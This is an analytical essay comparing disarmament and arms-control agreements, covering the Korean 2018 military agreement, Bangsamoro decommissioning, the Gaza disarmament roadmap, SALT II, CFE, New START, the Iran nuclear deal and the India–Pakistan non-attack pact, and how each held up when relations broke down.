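North and South Korea adopted their military agreement of 19 September 2018 as an annex to the Pyongyang Joint Declaration, a summit document that also covered economic cooperation, divided families and denuclearisation. The annex banned hostile acts on land, at sea and in the air and set up no-fly zones along the border, according to OhmyNews' eighth-anniversary report, *이 대통령 "북미대화, 평화체제 논의로 발전시킬 것"*. It also provided for a trial withdrawal of guard posts from the Demilitarized Zone and the disarming of the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, where soldiers from the two sides face each other. By the end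 of 2018 each side had withdrawn from 11 guard posts and inspected the other's withdrawals.

No written term tied any of this to sanctions or nuclear weapons, the issues that stalled the wider process. In Hanoi in February 2019, Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, could not agree on how much sanctions relief the North should get for closing its main nuclear complex.

Some parts of the military agreement held after Hanoi, but others stalled. The guard posts stayed empty and the Joint Security Area stayed unarmed. But a planned joint military committee never met, and the North did not join the planned search for the remains of soldiers killed in the Korean War. The North also broke the agreement at times, such as by firing coastal artillery in a prohibited area in November 2019. South Korea's defence ministry counted 17 clear violations by the end of 2022, 15 of them in that year.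 The agreement formally lasted nearly five years after the failure at Hanoi, but compliance was getting much worse well before it ended.

South Korea used one clause of the military agreement as leverage in a separate dispute and could not keep the others. In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, which broke United Nations resolutions but not the agreement. South Korea's conservative government responded by suspending the no-fly clause, which had restricted its own surveillance flights, and left the rest in place. The North renounced the whole agreement the next day and began putting soldiers and heavy weapons back into its guard posts. South Korea suspended the remaining clauses in June 2024, after the North sent balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

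South Korea has tried to revive the 2018 agreement since Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025. He stopped propaganda broadcasts across the border within days and promised that August to restore the agreement step by step. His government was still reviewing a partial restoration that would include the no-fly zones as of September 2026, according to OhmyNews. The Korea Times' *Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime on Korean Peninsula* (2026) reports a speech in which Lee called the agreement a milestone for his government's work but acknowledged that dialogue with the North had stopped. Three days after the speech, an explosion in the DMZ injured three South Korean service members. Yi (2026) reports in *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* that Seoul blamed North Korean mines and the US-led United Nations Command called the incident a violation of the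 1953 armistice. On 1 October Lee said he would keep taking practical steps to reduce tension.

South Korea can stop its own flights near the border without the North's consent, though it would lose some surveillance, but it needs the North's cooperation to restore mutual inspections and the military hotline. Moon Jae-in, who signed the 2018 declaration as president, wants the hotline reconnected first. At the anniversary ceremony, he said that the two Koreas had made the agreement because they distrusted each other, and that inter-Korean talks should not have been allowed to stop when North Korea's talks with the United States ran into trouble at Hanoi. The record partly supports him. The written limits outlasted Hanoi, but the meetings that might have adapted them did not take place.

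### Bangsamoro

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) spent decades fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. Its 2014 peace agreement with the government provided for an autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, and for the decommissioning of 40,000 fighters and 7,200 weapons in four phases. An independent body led by Turkey, with members from Norway and Brunei, supervises the decommissioning.

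The decommissioning phases depend on political steps. The first phase, in June 2015, was mostly symbolic and covered 145 fighters and 75 weapons. The second had to wait until voters approved a law creating the region, but support for the law in the Philippine Congress had collapsed in January 2015, when 44 police commandos died in a clash with the MILF and other fighters. Congress passed a law only in 2018, and voters approved it in early 2019. Decommissioning resumed that September, after a four-year freeze during which both sides knew what would restart it.

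By July 2024, 26,145 fighters and 4,625 weapons had gone through decommissioning, about 65% and 64% of the totals, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026). In 2025 the MILF deferred the last phase, which covers about 14,000 fighters and 2,450 weapons. It complained that the government had not delivered the promised economic support, and claimed that no decommissioned fighter had successfully returned to civilian life. The government replied that it had spent about 4 billion pesos on such support since 2019 and given each fighter another 100,000 pesos in cash. The spending comes to roughly 153,000 pesos per fighter, excluding the cash. Both accounts could be true, because training and health insurance do not guarantee a living.

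The dispute is also about power. In 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. made Abdulraof Macacua, a former MILF commander, head of the regional government in place of the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim. The MILF removed Macacua as its military chief in June 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *Murad awaits Marcos response on unfinished Bangsamoro peace process* (2026). In the region's first parliamentary election, on 14 September, Macacua's party won 31 of the 80 seats and the MILF's party won 30, according to Daily Tribune's *MILF peace deal awaits Marcos-Murad meeting* (2026).

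The election completed the political half of the agreement before disarmament was finished, the reverse of what happened in Northern Ireland. Eleven days later the two sides met in Kuala Lumpur and set up a working group to draft a new timetable. They also changed how they deliver economic support and extended two joint security bodies, one until September 2027 and the other until September 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Philippines, Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirm KL peace commitments after Bangsamoro elections* (2026) quotes the MILF's chief negotiator, Mohagher Iqbal: "We do not meet to reopen what we settled."

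The last phase and the exit agreement that would formally end the process were still pending in late October. Murad had written to Marcos on 1 October to ask for a meeting, and *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM* (Guay, 2026) reported in early November that the president had met MILF leaders. The political scientist Yasmira Moner told a radio interviewer that an unsigned peace process "can be erased". She wants both leaders to finish it before Marcos's term ends in June 2028.

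The MILF's leaders keep some bargaining power by holding back the last phase, partly at their own fighters' expense. The 14,000 fighters still waiting have yet to receive 100,000 pesos each in cash, or about 1.4 billion pesos in total. The government saves that money for now, but still faces a large armed force that its former commander no longer fully controls and that has not fully moved into politics.

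A separate programme is still collecting weapons from the public. The army and the president's peace office started it in July 2024 in parts of the Bangsamoro and a neighbouring region, with support from the United Nations Development Programme. It had collected 3,016 weapons by December 2026, when soldiers cut up 264 of them, according to *Army destroys surrendered rifles, grenade launchers in Maguindanao* (2026). That is about two-thirds as many as the MILF has given up in more than a decade. The programme can continue because residents hand in weapons through mayors and local army units, so neither the MILF nor the government has to concede anything first, but for the same reason it cannot replace the decommissioning of an organised force.

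### Gaza

The plan that Trump announced in September 2025 to end the war in Gaza made disarmament one part of a very large package. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) endorsed the plan that November. Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, had to release its hostages, give up any role in government and put its weapons "permanently beyond use" under independent monitors. Israel had to stop fighting, release prisoners, let in aid and withdraw in stages from all but a strip along the border. The plan also provided for reconstruction, an international force, a committee of Palestinian technocrats to run Gaza, and possibly a path to Palestinian statehood. The Board of Peace, a new body chaired by Trump, would oversee all this.

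Some steps had a date or a clear trigger. Israel's public acceptance started a 72-hour period for the return of the hostages, and the release of prisoners followed. The two sides completed that exchange, though the return of remains took longer. The plan also linked Israel's withdrawal to disarmament, but did not specify which had to come first. Israel would withdraw according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization", which the Israeli army, the international force, the guarantors and the United States would agree on later.

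In March 2026 the Board proposed that Hamas surrender all its weapons within 250 days, including assault rifles in the first 90. *Hollow Promises* (International Crisis Group, 2026) reports that the proposal contained no explicit link to Israeli withdrawal. Hamas and the other factions refused it. They wanted Israel to carry out the first part of the ceasefire and then to withdraw as they disarmed. In May the Board told the Security Council that Hamas's refusal to disarm was the main obstacle to rebuilding and a political settlement (Massoud, 2026, *Hamas refusal to disarm is still main obstacle*).

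After further talks, the factions accepted a new roadmap on 30 July. Under Article 8, as published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), Hamas would start to give up its heavy weapons and tunnels only after Israel had met its earlier commitments, the Palestinian committee of technocrats had entered Gaza and the international force had deployed. Disarmament and withdrawal would then proceed in linked phases, and a verification committee would certify each phase before the next began. The technocrats would store the weapons, and none would go to Israel. Axios' *Trump touts "historic" agreement to disarm Hamas, rebuild Gaza* (2026) put the whole sequence at seven to eight months.

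After Netanyahu met Board officials on 3 August, the Board announced that Israeli troops would pull back only when Hamas had given up all its weapons. OPB's *Netanyahu rejects Trump's Gaza Peace Plan, demands Hamas disarm first* (2026) reports that Netanyahu rejected the roadmap outright six days later. Kobi Michael, an Israeli security researcher, told JNS in *Inside the growing rift between Israel and Trump's Board of Peace* that the roadmap required compromises that Israel had never agreed to. He objected in particular to leaving the weapons in Gaza. On 17 August Trump's envoy Jared Kushner gave Hamas 60 to 90 days to begin disarming.

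That period ended in mid-November without a handover. Netanyahu said that month that Hamas had "not surrendered a single weapon", according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu responds to Board of Peace*. By then he was leading a caretaker government after Israel's 27 October election, and a Board adviser was publicly accusing Israel of failing to honour its commitments. On 29 November Israel approved the entry of the international force. Israel had still not let in the Palestinian committee, according to The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza 'turning point'*. The Board was also asking Israel to let future police officers leave for training in Egypt and return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*.

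Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, told the Security Council on 30 November that both sides had been slow. Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* quotes his warning that neither may treat the other's delay as "license for its own inaction". That rule is sensible for independent obligations, but the roadmap makes most of these obligations depend on each other. If Hamas must wait for the committee, and Israel will not admit the committee, Hamas can fairly say that its own obligations are not yet due.

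Both sides gain something from the freeze. Israel keeps control of well over half of Gaza, and Hamas keeps its weapons and its rule over most of the population. The Times of Israel doubts that Hamas would give these up, since it has survived the worst of the war and no foreign contingent intends to disarm it by force. Crisis Group gives more weight to Hamas's belief that Israel will stay or attack again whatever Hamas does. Both explanations can be true, and under either one Hamas has little reason to make the first concession. Gaza's civilians suffer most from the freeze. According to Crisis Group, Israeli attacks killed more than 1,200 people there between the start of the ceasefire and August 2026.

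Tying these issues together has done the clearest damage to rebuilding. The plan called for full aid, including repairs to water systems and hospitals, to enter as soon as the parties accepted the plan, with no condition about weapons. Deliveries have improved but remain restricted, and a Board official told Berman, in *BoP official*, that reconstruction would begin only when Gaza was fully demilitarised. Crisis Group wants governments to separate aid from disarmament while keeping disarmament and withdrawal in step. Netanyahu objects that Hamas has used cement for tunnels and water pipes for missile launchers. This is a serious reason to inspect cement and pipes, but it does little to justify delaying everything else.

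### Was a separate agreement available?

A stand-alone agreement would have avoided many of these delays, but only if the parties had been willing to sign one. Britain came close to testing this in Northern Ireland when, from March 1995, it required the IRA to begin disarming before Sinn Féin could join full negotiations. The IRA refused. An international panel under the former US senator George Mitchell then recommended that disarmament take place during the talks instead, but shortly afterwards, in February 1996, the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. The IRA did not disarm during the talks either, and the parties reached an agreement before it had given up any weapons.

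The two Gaza proposals of 2026 are another rough test. Hamas rejected the proposal that did not explicitly link disarmament to withdrawal and accepted the one that did, while Israel insisted on disarmament first. This suggests that Hamas would not have signed a separate disarmament agreement. It does not prove that Hamas would have disarmed, because accepting a roadmap is much easier than handing over rockets. In the Philippines, the government's 1996 peace agreement with an older rebel group, the Moro National Liberation Front, contained no full disarmament programme, and many of the group's fighters kept their weapons. For an armed group that is weaker than its opponent, weapons are usually the main thing it has to trade. In all three places, the likely alternative to disarmament within a wider settlement was no disarmament at all.

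Hamas officials often cite Northern Ireland as a precedent, because disarmament there was slow and tied to political progress. But Sinn Féin, the IRA's ally, had ministers in government and could expect to have them again, whereas the Gaza plan excludes Hamas from any role in governing the territory. Mladenov has said that a party that renounces armed activity could compete in Palestinian elections, but many foreign governments publicly oppose even that. A package makes a concession easier only if it includes something the conceding party wants.

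The two cases between states are different, because smaller agreements were probably available. In June 2004 the two Koreas' generals agreed on radio contact between their warships and an end to propaganda along the border, without a summit and in the middle of a nuclear crisis. That agreement also suffered when relations worsened, and South Korea resumed propaganda broadcasts in 2010 after blaming the North for sinking one of its warships. In the Middle East, some of the governments in ACRS might have signed a separate agreement on the naval rules if Egypt had not insisted on taking up nuclear weapons at the same time. A stand-alone treaty on missiles or nuclear weapons was never close to being agreed.

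So embedding seldom destroyed an agreement that the parties could otherwise have had. The way they ordered the steps did more avoidable harm. The Bangsamoro timetable was clear, and although a four-year political delay also delayed disarmament, the MILF then decommissioned about 26,000 fighters in five years. In Northern Ireland and Gaza, the texts left the order open, and each side read them as requiring the other to act first. But a clear order would not have been enough in Gaza, because Israel rejected the July roadmap over the order it set.

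It also mattered whether a party could reverse its steps. The weapons the IRA destroyed stayed destroyed through every later crisis, while North Korea began rearming its guard posts within days of renouncing the 2018 agreement. Permanent steps are safer once taken, but their permanence makes it harder to persuade a party to take them. Storing weapons under outside supervision is a compromise between permanent and reversible steps. In May 2000 the IRA's promise to let outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps helped bring back devolved government before the group had destroyed any weapons, and the Gaza roadmap would likewise begin by storing heavy weapons. Hamas could accept this partly because the weapons would remain in Palestinian hands inside Gaza, which is also one of Israel's main reasons for rejecting it.

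## Stand-alone limits when relations broke down

When relations break down, governments can refuse to ratify even a stand-alone agreement, suspend it or leave it. They did so with SALT II, New START, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An agreement between India and Pakistan has continued through several military crises, but it requires very little of either country.

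### SALT II

SALT II capped each superpower's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with several warheads or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in June 1979. It was already struggling in the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee had backed it by only nine votes to six. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended the effort to ratify it, which might have failed anyway.

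When Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, he said that the United States would keep to the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. As a candidate, Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed," but he adopted nearly the same policy in 1982. The policy continued even after the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva arms talks in November 1983, which left the two governments without nuclear negotiations for over a year.

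Both superpowers had practical reasons for restraint. American planners feared what Moscow might do without limits, because the largest Soviet missile could have carried many more than the ten warheads the treaty allowed, and Soviet factories were still producing missiles quickly. Moscow had little to gain from racing a richer opponent. Each side could also count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, so neither could stop the checks by turning inspectors away. The Soviet Union made verification harder, however, by encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests.

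But the two governments did not carry out the whole treaty. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, and it never scrapped the roughly 250 it would have had to if the treaty had entered into force. The limits did constrain the United States, since in 1985 Reagan had an older missile submarine dismantled to make room for a new one.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty's limits. He accused Moscow of several violations, including a second new type of land-based missile where the treaty allowed only one. Moscow said the missile was a modernised version of an old one. That November the US Air Force brought into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the 1,320 limit allowed. By then Reagan and Gorbachev had met twice, and the treaty's planned term had run out at the end of 1985. So the informal limits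 lasted through the worst years of the early 1980s and ended when relations were improving, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

### The CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty of 1990 allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and capped four other types of weapon. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and by 1999 three of its former members had joined NATO, so ceilings for two blocs no longer made sense. In November 1999, at an OSCE summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that set ceilings for each country instead. It also strengthened the rule that no state may keep forces in another without that state's consent.

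Russia had troops in Georgia and Moldova against both countries' wishes. In the Istanbul commitments, it promised to withdraw from Moldova by the end of 2002, close two bases in Georgia by July 2001 and negotiate over two others. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises. They argued that Russia would otherwise be breaking the treaty's rule on host-country consent from the day it took effect. Russia replied that the commitments were political promises with no legal connection to ratification, and that by 2001 it had removed its heavy weapons covered by the treaty from Moldova.

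Both sides had a case. The conference's final act referred to the promises, so NATO could reasonably treat them as part of the bargain, but the adapted treaty did not require them to be kept before it could enter into force. All 30 parties had to ratify the treaty, and only the parliaments of Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine approved it.

NATO's pressure may have had some effect, as Russia closed one Georgian base in 2001 and left two more by the end of 2007. But Russia kept more than a thousand soldiers in Moldova's breakaway region of Transdniestria, and Georgia disputed Russia's claim to have closed a base in Abkhazia.

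The old treaty still restricted how many heavy weapons Russia could keep in the north and south of its territory, including near Chechnya. The Baltic states joined NATO in 2004, but the treaty did not limit forces there because they were not parties to it and it had no provision for new members. Lippert describes Russia's complaint as a matter of "indivisible security", the principle that no state should become safer at another's expense. He argues that a state may abandon a limit when its rivals grow stronger by other means, even if those rivals obey it.

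Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007. It wanted NATO to ratify the adapted version, bring the Baltic states into the treaty and lift the restrictions on Russian territory. It also objected to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Albertson and Sokov (2023), in *Beyond New START*, report that Russia relied on the Vienna Convention's article on fundamental change of circumstances. NATO governments replied that the treaty contained no right to suspend it. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and kept troops in both. This ended any realistic prospect that NATO would ratify the adapted treaty.

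NATO members kept sending Russia data on their forces until late 2011. Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and left the treaty in November 2023, during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It blamed NATO's enlargement, most recently to Finland, and NATO members responded to the withdrawal by suspending the treaty. Russia had remained a party for nearly 16 years after it stopped carrying out its obligations.

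Ratifying the adapted treaty in the early 2000s would have updated the limits and given Russia fewer reasons to leave. Ratification would more likely have kept inspectors and data moving between Russia and NATO for a few more years than prevented the war in Ukraine. A government planning to conquer a neighbour would probably not have let limits on its army stop it, so Lippert goes too far in attributing the war largely to the failure of conventional arms control, including the failure to revise existing agreements.

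### New START

New START, the 2010 successor to earlier strategic arms treaties, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was more intrusive than SALT II because it counted warheads as well as launchers. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot count the warheads inside the missiles, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

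For over a decade, the United States and Russia kept New START apart from their other disputes. Albertson and Sokov note that it survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, the sanctions that followed and Russia's violation of the INF Treaty. In 2021 the two presidents extended it for five years. But the two countries had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and restarting them required Russia's agreement while relations were getting much worse.

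In August 2022, six months into the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused an American inspection under New START. It wanted written guarantees that sanctions would not prevent its own inspectors from travelling to the United States. That November it cancelled a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission two days before it was due to start, apparently to the surprise of its own diplomats. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and NATO sought its defeat in Ukraine. The war had some connection with the treaty's subject, because Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases and Putin accused the West of helping with the attacks.

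Russia again cited a fundamental change of circumstances to justify the suspension. It argued that Western aid to Ukraine contradicted the principle of indivisible security in New START's preamble, and that it would not have signed the treaty without that principle. An American official, Mallory Stewart, replied that Russia's own conduct had changed the circumstances. The Vienna Convention supports her reply, because a state may not rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, but no court was going to settle the matter. Russia's argument shows how a government can use a general phrase in a treaty's preamble to link the treaty to a separate war.

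Russia said it would respect the numerical limits but stop providing data and most notifications. It would still announce ballistic missile launches, because a separate 1988 agreement requires this. Washington then stopped sending its own data. When the two sides last exchanged figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but the department could not be sure without inspections.

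Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" after 2023. That is harsh, since a ceiling that both sides roughly observe still helps military planners. But Albertson values data about the other side's forces more than the ceiling itself, and the suspension cut off most of that data.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises Trump for rejecting the offer. Trump called the treaty a bad deal and said Russia was violating it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that a treaty with Russia alone was "simply inappropriate",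 according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia answered that any wider treaty would have to include Britain and France.

The war in Ukraine therefore does not fully explain the treaty's end. Because of the war, the parties lost their inspections. They also lost years in which they might have negotiated a successor, since Russia refused nuclear talks while the West was arming Ukraine. But by 2026 Russia was offering to keep the limits while the war continued, and the United States declined mainly because of China.

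Albertson's 2023 study complicates the case for separate treaties. He argues that Washington concentrated on New START and neglected other negotiations, so the treaty "stood alone and exposed" when relations worsened. He would rather run several sets of talks at once, linked enough to allow trades between them but able to finish separately. This might help governments reach agreements, but it is less clear that it would protect those agreements afterwards. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 even though the INF, CFE and START I treaties were all in force.

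### Strategic arms after New START

No treaty now caps the American and Russian strategic arsenals. Some narrower rules are still legally in force, including the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military contact they had suspended in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

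Proposals for a Ukraine settlement briefly included strategic arms control. Under a 28-point American peace plan leaked in November 2025, the United States and Russia would extend their nuclear arms-control treaties. The plan named START I, which had expired in 2009, presumably in error for New START. The 20-point version that President Volodymyr Zelensky published in December covered Ukraine's own non-nuclear status but dropped the point about American and Russian weapons.

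Negotiators raised the subject again in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, where American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations were discussing a settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said both powers saw a need to start arms talks soon. He ruled out an informal deal, reported by Axios, to observe the old limits for six months, saying any extension had to be formal. The arms limits were discussed at the same venue as the Ukraine settlement but were not part of it. If the parties had embedded them in the settlement, the limits would have had to wait for an agreement on territory that Russia and Ukraine still had not reached in November.

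That month Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, where they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association found the declaration weaker than the one the three countries made with Britain and France in 2022, which at least mentioned disarmament.

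The Shenzhen declaration also covered fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the powers of the International Criminal Court, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. But it did not make any of these subjects depend on another, and Putin said it would not force anyone to comply. A government can easily sign such a text during a war because the text requires no action.

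Albertson's 2026 proposal is for a new treaty between the United States and Russia with inspections, data exchanges, and high ceilings or none. It would last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could leave if China's arsenal grew too much, and Russia could leave if American missile defences did. With these clauses, each side would know in advance what might make the other leave, but the treaty would depend partly on China, which has shown no interest in helping it succeed.

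### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted close inspection and limits of up to 15 years on its uranium enrichment, and the other parties lifted sanctions. The agreement was stand-alone in that it did not require Iran and the West to settle any other dispute. But it did involve a trade across issues, because Iran gave up nuclear capacity in return for access to oil markets and banks.

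The deal did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah. President Barack Obama's officials thought that an Iranian bomb was the most urgent danger, and that Iran would demand concessions for every issue they added. Iran refused to negotiate over its missiles, which partly made up for its old air force. Gulf governments also did not want Washington and Tehran to bargain over their region without them. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal only "called upon" Iran not to test missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and Iran kept testing missiles that it said were not designed for that purpose.

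When Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, he complained that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for terrorism, and that sanctions relief had given the Iranian government money to spend on both. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Two weeks later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out 12 demands for a new agreement, including that Iran stop supporting Hezbollah and withdraw from Syria.

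The omissions made it easier to argue for leaving, but Trump had other reasons. He had promised during his 2016 campaign to undo the deal, and he objected that its main nuclear limits would expire. In early 2018 British, French and German diplomats tried to keep him in by negotiating a supplementary understanding with the State Department. By most accounts, they made progress on long-range missiles but could not agree on the expiry dates. Adding missile limits to the original deal might therefore not have satisfied him, and Iran would probably not have signed a deal that included them.

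Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year after the American exit, then began to exceed them step by step. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, but by 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Israel attacked Iran that June, while Iran was in nuclear talks with the United States, and American aircraft joined the attack, bombing three nuclear sites. Iran then restricted inspections further.

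Britain, France and Germany responded in August 2025 with a procedure called snapback. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The three governments offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they found its response inadequate. The sanctions returned in late September. They included restrictions on missiles and arms sales, so a nuclear breach revived limits that the deal itself had left out. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions as unlawful, arguing that the United States had broken the deal first.

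The argument about scope resumed in early 2026. *Iran upbeat after US talks but Vance says 'red lines' not met* (Millard, 2026) reports that Iran wanted to discuss only its nuclear programme, while the United States had pushed to include missiles and armed groups. On 17 February Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the two sides had agreed on guiding principles for a deal. Eleven days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed.

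A ceasefire began in April, and diplomats began building a wider package around it. In May, AP's *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* described a draft under which Iran would clear its mines from the strait within 30 days, while the United States would gradually lift its blockade of Iranian ports and relax oil sanctions. The two sides would negotiate over the enriched uranium during a 60-day extension of the ceasefire. Putting the strait first made sense for the world economy, but it meant the nuclear talks would depend on peace there.

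The final 14-point memorandum of 17 June required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The details of the nuclear limits were in working papers that Iran had not signed. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Secret US-Iran proposals reveal fragile path toward broader nuclear deal*, report that American negotiators went ahead without Iran's signature partly to avoid delaying the next round. Vice President JD Vance said the deal would reward conduct rather than words.

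Araghchi said fighting resumed about two weeks later. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over the strait. The memorandum lapsed in August, and MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reports that the planned negotiations never took place. The shipping dispute had prevented nuclear talks from starting, much as the nuclear dispute between Egypt and Israel had earlier stopped work on rescuing sailors.

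Iran has since reversed its position on scope. In November Araghchi said that the two sides could find a fair formula on enrichment if it was part of a broader agreement covering Iran's security, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. He asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later, a reasonable question given that two rounds of nuclear talks had ended in attacks on Iran. But Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never enrich uranium again, and a broader agreement would add more disputes to talks that were already blocked. In early December the two governments were still exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan while American warships escorted tankers through the strait.

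### India and Pakistan

In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. Each must also send the other a list of its nuclear installations, with their latitude and longitude, every 1 January.

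India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every January since 1992, including after fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, during a long military standoff in 2002, and after the attacks on Mumbai in 2008. The hardest recent test came in 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and launched missile strikes in May, and the two countries fought for four days. Before the fighting, Pakistan had claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India, but the two countries still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026.

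The agreement places almost no burden on either government. It does not limit their arsenals, which have grown to roughly 170 or 180 warheads each, and it provides for no inspections. Analysts have doubted since the first exchange that the lists are complete. Neither government would gain much by withholding its list, since the other probably knows from satellite images where most of the plants are. Both also have good reason not to spread radioactive material across a shared border, even without an agreement.

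It is therefore hard to say how much the agreement restrains India and Pakistan. During the fighting in 2025, rumours spread that India had hit Kirana Hills, where Pakistan may store nuclear weapons. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. India may have avoided nuclear sites because of its promise, or because bombing them would have been extremely dangerous.

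### How much each limit demanded

The five agreements differ too much in what they demanded for their lifespans to be compared directly.

| Agreement | Main burden | How the parties checked | Result when relations broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Ceilings close to existing forces | Satellites | Both broadly kept the ceilings until 1986 |
| CFE Treaty | Large cuts, and limits on where Russia kept its weapons | Inspections and data | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
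| New START | Modest cuts | Inspections, data and satellites | Checks largely ended in 2023, while the limits roughly held until 2026 |
| Iran deal | Removal of two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and about 98% of its enriched uranium | Very close inspection | The United States left in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| India–Pakistan agreement | A promise not to attack, and a yearly list | None | The exchanges continue |

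Less demanding duties seem to have lasted longer here too. The least demanding agreement has the best record, and both superpowers kept the easier parts of SALT II, while the Soviet Union did not make the required cut. Inspections were often among the first duties that governments dropped, perhaps because a government can refuse entry to foreign officers at once and readmit them later, whereas building missiles is slow and expensive. Satellite monitoring made SALT II less vulnerable to this, but satellites could not have verified New START's warhead limit or seen inside Iran's enrichment plants.

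The weight of the duties does not explain everything, though. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 although it had not had to give up any weapons, while Iran, which had made the large physical concessions, stayed in for another year. Leaving was easy for the United States because its duties were light. It lost the limits on Iran's nuclear program, but Trump had never thought they were worth much.

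These agreements also needed further decisions, sometimes at bad times, and each decision gave a government an opportunity to demand something else in return. SALT II needed a Senate vote a few weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the adapted CFE Treaty needed 30 ratifications. New START needed Russia's consent to restart inspections and then a successor before 2026. Under the Iran deal, the American president had to renew sanctions waivers every few months, so Trump repeatedly had to approve a policy he had campaigned against. India and Pakistan, by contrast, only have to repeat a routine their diplomats have carried out for decades.

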